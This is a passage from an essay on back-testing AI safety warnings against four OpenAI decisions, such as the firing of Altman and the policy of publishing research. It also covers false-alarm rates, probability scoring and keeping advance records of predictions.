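The board had time to consider how removing Altman could backfire. Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A small strategy red team could have acted out the week after the removal, with one person playing an employee, another an investor and a third Altman. The person playing the employee might have asked why employees should accept the decision without a detailed explanation, and whether they could follow Altman to another company.

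Such an exercise might have made more difference here than in the other two cases. Sutskever testified that he later signed a letter calling for Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. So at least one director changed course after seeing the reaction, and he might have acted differently if he had expected it. The board could have kept its goal but prepared a fuller explanation, or first made sure that senior managers would support a successor. But each extra person it consulted could have warned Altman.

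### A warning that has not come true

A back-test that covers only suspected backfires overstates how often critics are right. OpenAI's early policy of publishing its research is a useful comparison because its founders saw it as a safety measure, while Alexander, Hassabis and others warned that it would be dangerous. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness.

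OpenAI published much of its research over the next few years. No one used it to build a superintelligence that escaped human control. On present evidence, the policy did not backfire as its critics feared, though it may have helped competitors.

The warning may still have been right. In reply to Alexander's post, Sutskever had said that OpenAI would become more secretive as its models improved, and it did. For example, it held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019. If the warning influenced OpenAI's plan to become more secretive, it may have helped prevent the harm it described, which could make it look like a false alarm afterwards.

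A critic can also be right about one danger and wrong about another. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* suggested that OpenAI would make it harder for groups that study long-term alignment problems to raise money. The post named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as one such group, but Open Philanthropy increased its funding for the institute later that year. A back-test should therefore score each predicted harm separately.

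The table gives the answers for all four decisions.

| Decision | Was the harmful route on record beforehand? | Method most likely to raise it | Would hearing it have changed the decision? | How sure is the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI, 2015 | The race: before ChatGPT, but after the founding | Pre-mortem that asks how success could do harm | Probably not | Disputed |
| Early work on RLHF, from 2017 | Yes, in 2020, but after the work began | Dark logic model, with an estimate for each step | Probably not | Disputed, and perhaps small |
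| Dismissing Altman, 2023 | No known warning | Red team that acts out the reaction | Possibly, at least in how the board did it | Fairly sure for oversight, unclear for AI safety |
| Publishing OpenAI's research, from 2015 | Yes, within days | Seeking out people who disagree | Perhaps: OpenAI planned to share less later | No sign of the feared catastrophe |

### Why false warnings matter

Suppose planners are considering 100 projects, 90 good and 10 harmful. Two groups of critics each warn about 8 of the harmful projects. One group is selective and warns about only 9 of the good ones, while the other warns about 81. The last row of the table shows what planners would gain or lose by cancelling every project a group warned about, if a good project gains 10 points and a harmful one loses 15, as in the licensing example.

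| | Selective critics | Critics who object to nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful projects they warn about | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good projects they warn about | 9 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Warnings that are right | 47 percent | 9 percent |
| Effect of cancelling those projects | +30 points | −690 points |

A back-test limited to the 10 harmful projects would give both groups the same excellent score. But the second group's warnings are useless, because the projects it warns about do harm slightly less often than projects picked at random.

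AI safety is likely to produce many false warnings because somebody objects to nearly every plan. When people divide over a question, as they did over openness, one side will seem to have predicted whatever happens. If Altman and Musk had not founded OpenAI and Google had used its lead to gain dangerous power, people might now quote Altman's email of May 2015 as the warning everyone ignored.

### An available warning is not a working method

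A back-test can show that a warning was available. Someone described the danger of an arms race in 2017, and someone described the danger of faster deployment in 2020, so people knew enough at the time to foresee both. But a back-test cannot show that a pre-mortem or a red team would have produced the warning, that the planners would have believed it, or that they would have found a safer alternative.

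The emails about openness show how large that gap can be. The founders received a detailed objection, understood it and answered it within a day, but they kept publishing. This doesn't settle whether they were right to continue. In a back-test, an objection on record counts only as rung 1 of the evidence ladder, and these cases contain little evidence for the higher rungs.

Four hand-picked decisions also cannot show how often any method succeeds, and a different four might make the critics look better or worse. The guesses about which method would have identified each danger are themselves open to hindsight bias, because the people making them already know what the danger was.

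### A record made in advance

Planners can avoid most of these problems by recording their expectations before they act. The table shows, with invented details, what the licensing coalition might write down.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and the alternative | Launch the national campaign, or spend nothing on licensing this year |
| Each person's estimate of harm, made privately and dated | 20, 30 and 55 percent |
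| Each objection, as a prediction that somebody can check | By the end of 2027, a committee will add a clause that overrides stricter state laws (10 percent) |
| What changed because of the objection | The coalition will withdraw its support if the clause appears |
| When to score the prediction, and who does it | February 2028, by a lawyer who had no part in the campaign |

The fourth entry lets the scorer mark a warning that people acted on, so it does not count as a false alarm. The record should also include plans nobody objected to and plans the coalition cancelled, because the coalition cannot calculate the share of false warnings without them.

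On the scoring date, the lawyer can square the difference between each probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the clause a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 if it never appears and 0.81 if it does. If a tenth of all predicted harms occur, a person who says 10 percent every time will average 0.09, and critics show skill only if they average less than that. These scores cover only the separate steps towards harm, since the campaign's overall effect will usually remain unknown.

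Some decisions have to stay secret. A board considering dismissing its chief executive cannot publish its members' doubts, but it could leave a sealed, dated record of them with a lawyer and agree to open it two years later. Members may still hesitate to write candidly, since a court can order them to hand over such records. Private writing can also become public unexpectedly, as the OpenAI founders' emails about openness did ten years after they were written.

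Cancelled plans are the hardest to score because they have no results. A funder could learn something about them by using a lottery to choose among proposals that it considers as likely to be worth funding as not. It would expect to lose nothing by doing this, and it could compare what happened with and without its money.

The funder could test a method in a similar way, by randomly choosing which proposals get a pre-mortem or a red team. If 10 percent of projects normally do harm and the method halves that, the funder would need about 435 proposals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few AI safety funders make that many comparable grants, so several would have to pool their records. It would be easier to test whether the method changes plans. If reviewers normally change 20 percent of plans and the method raises this to 40 percent, about 80 proposals in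 each group would be enough, though the funder would still have to find out whether the changes made the projects safer.
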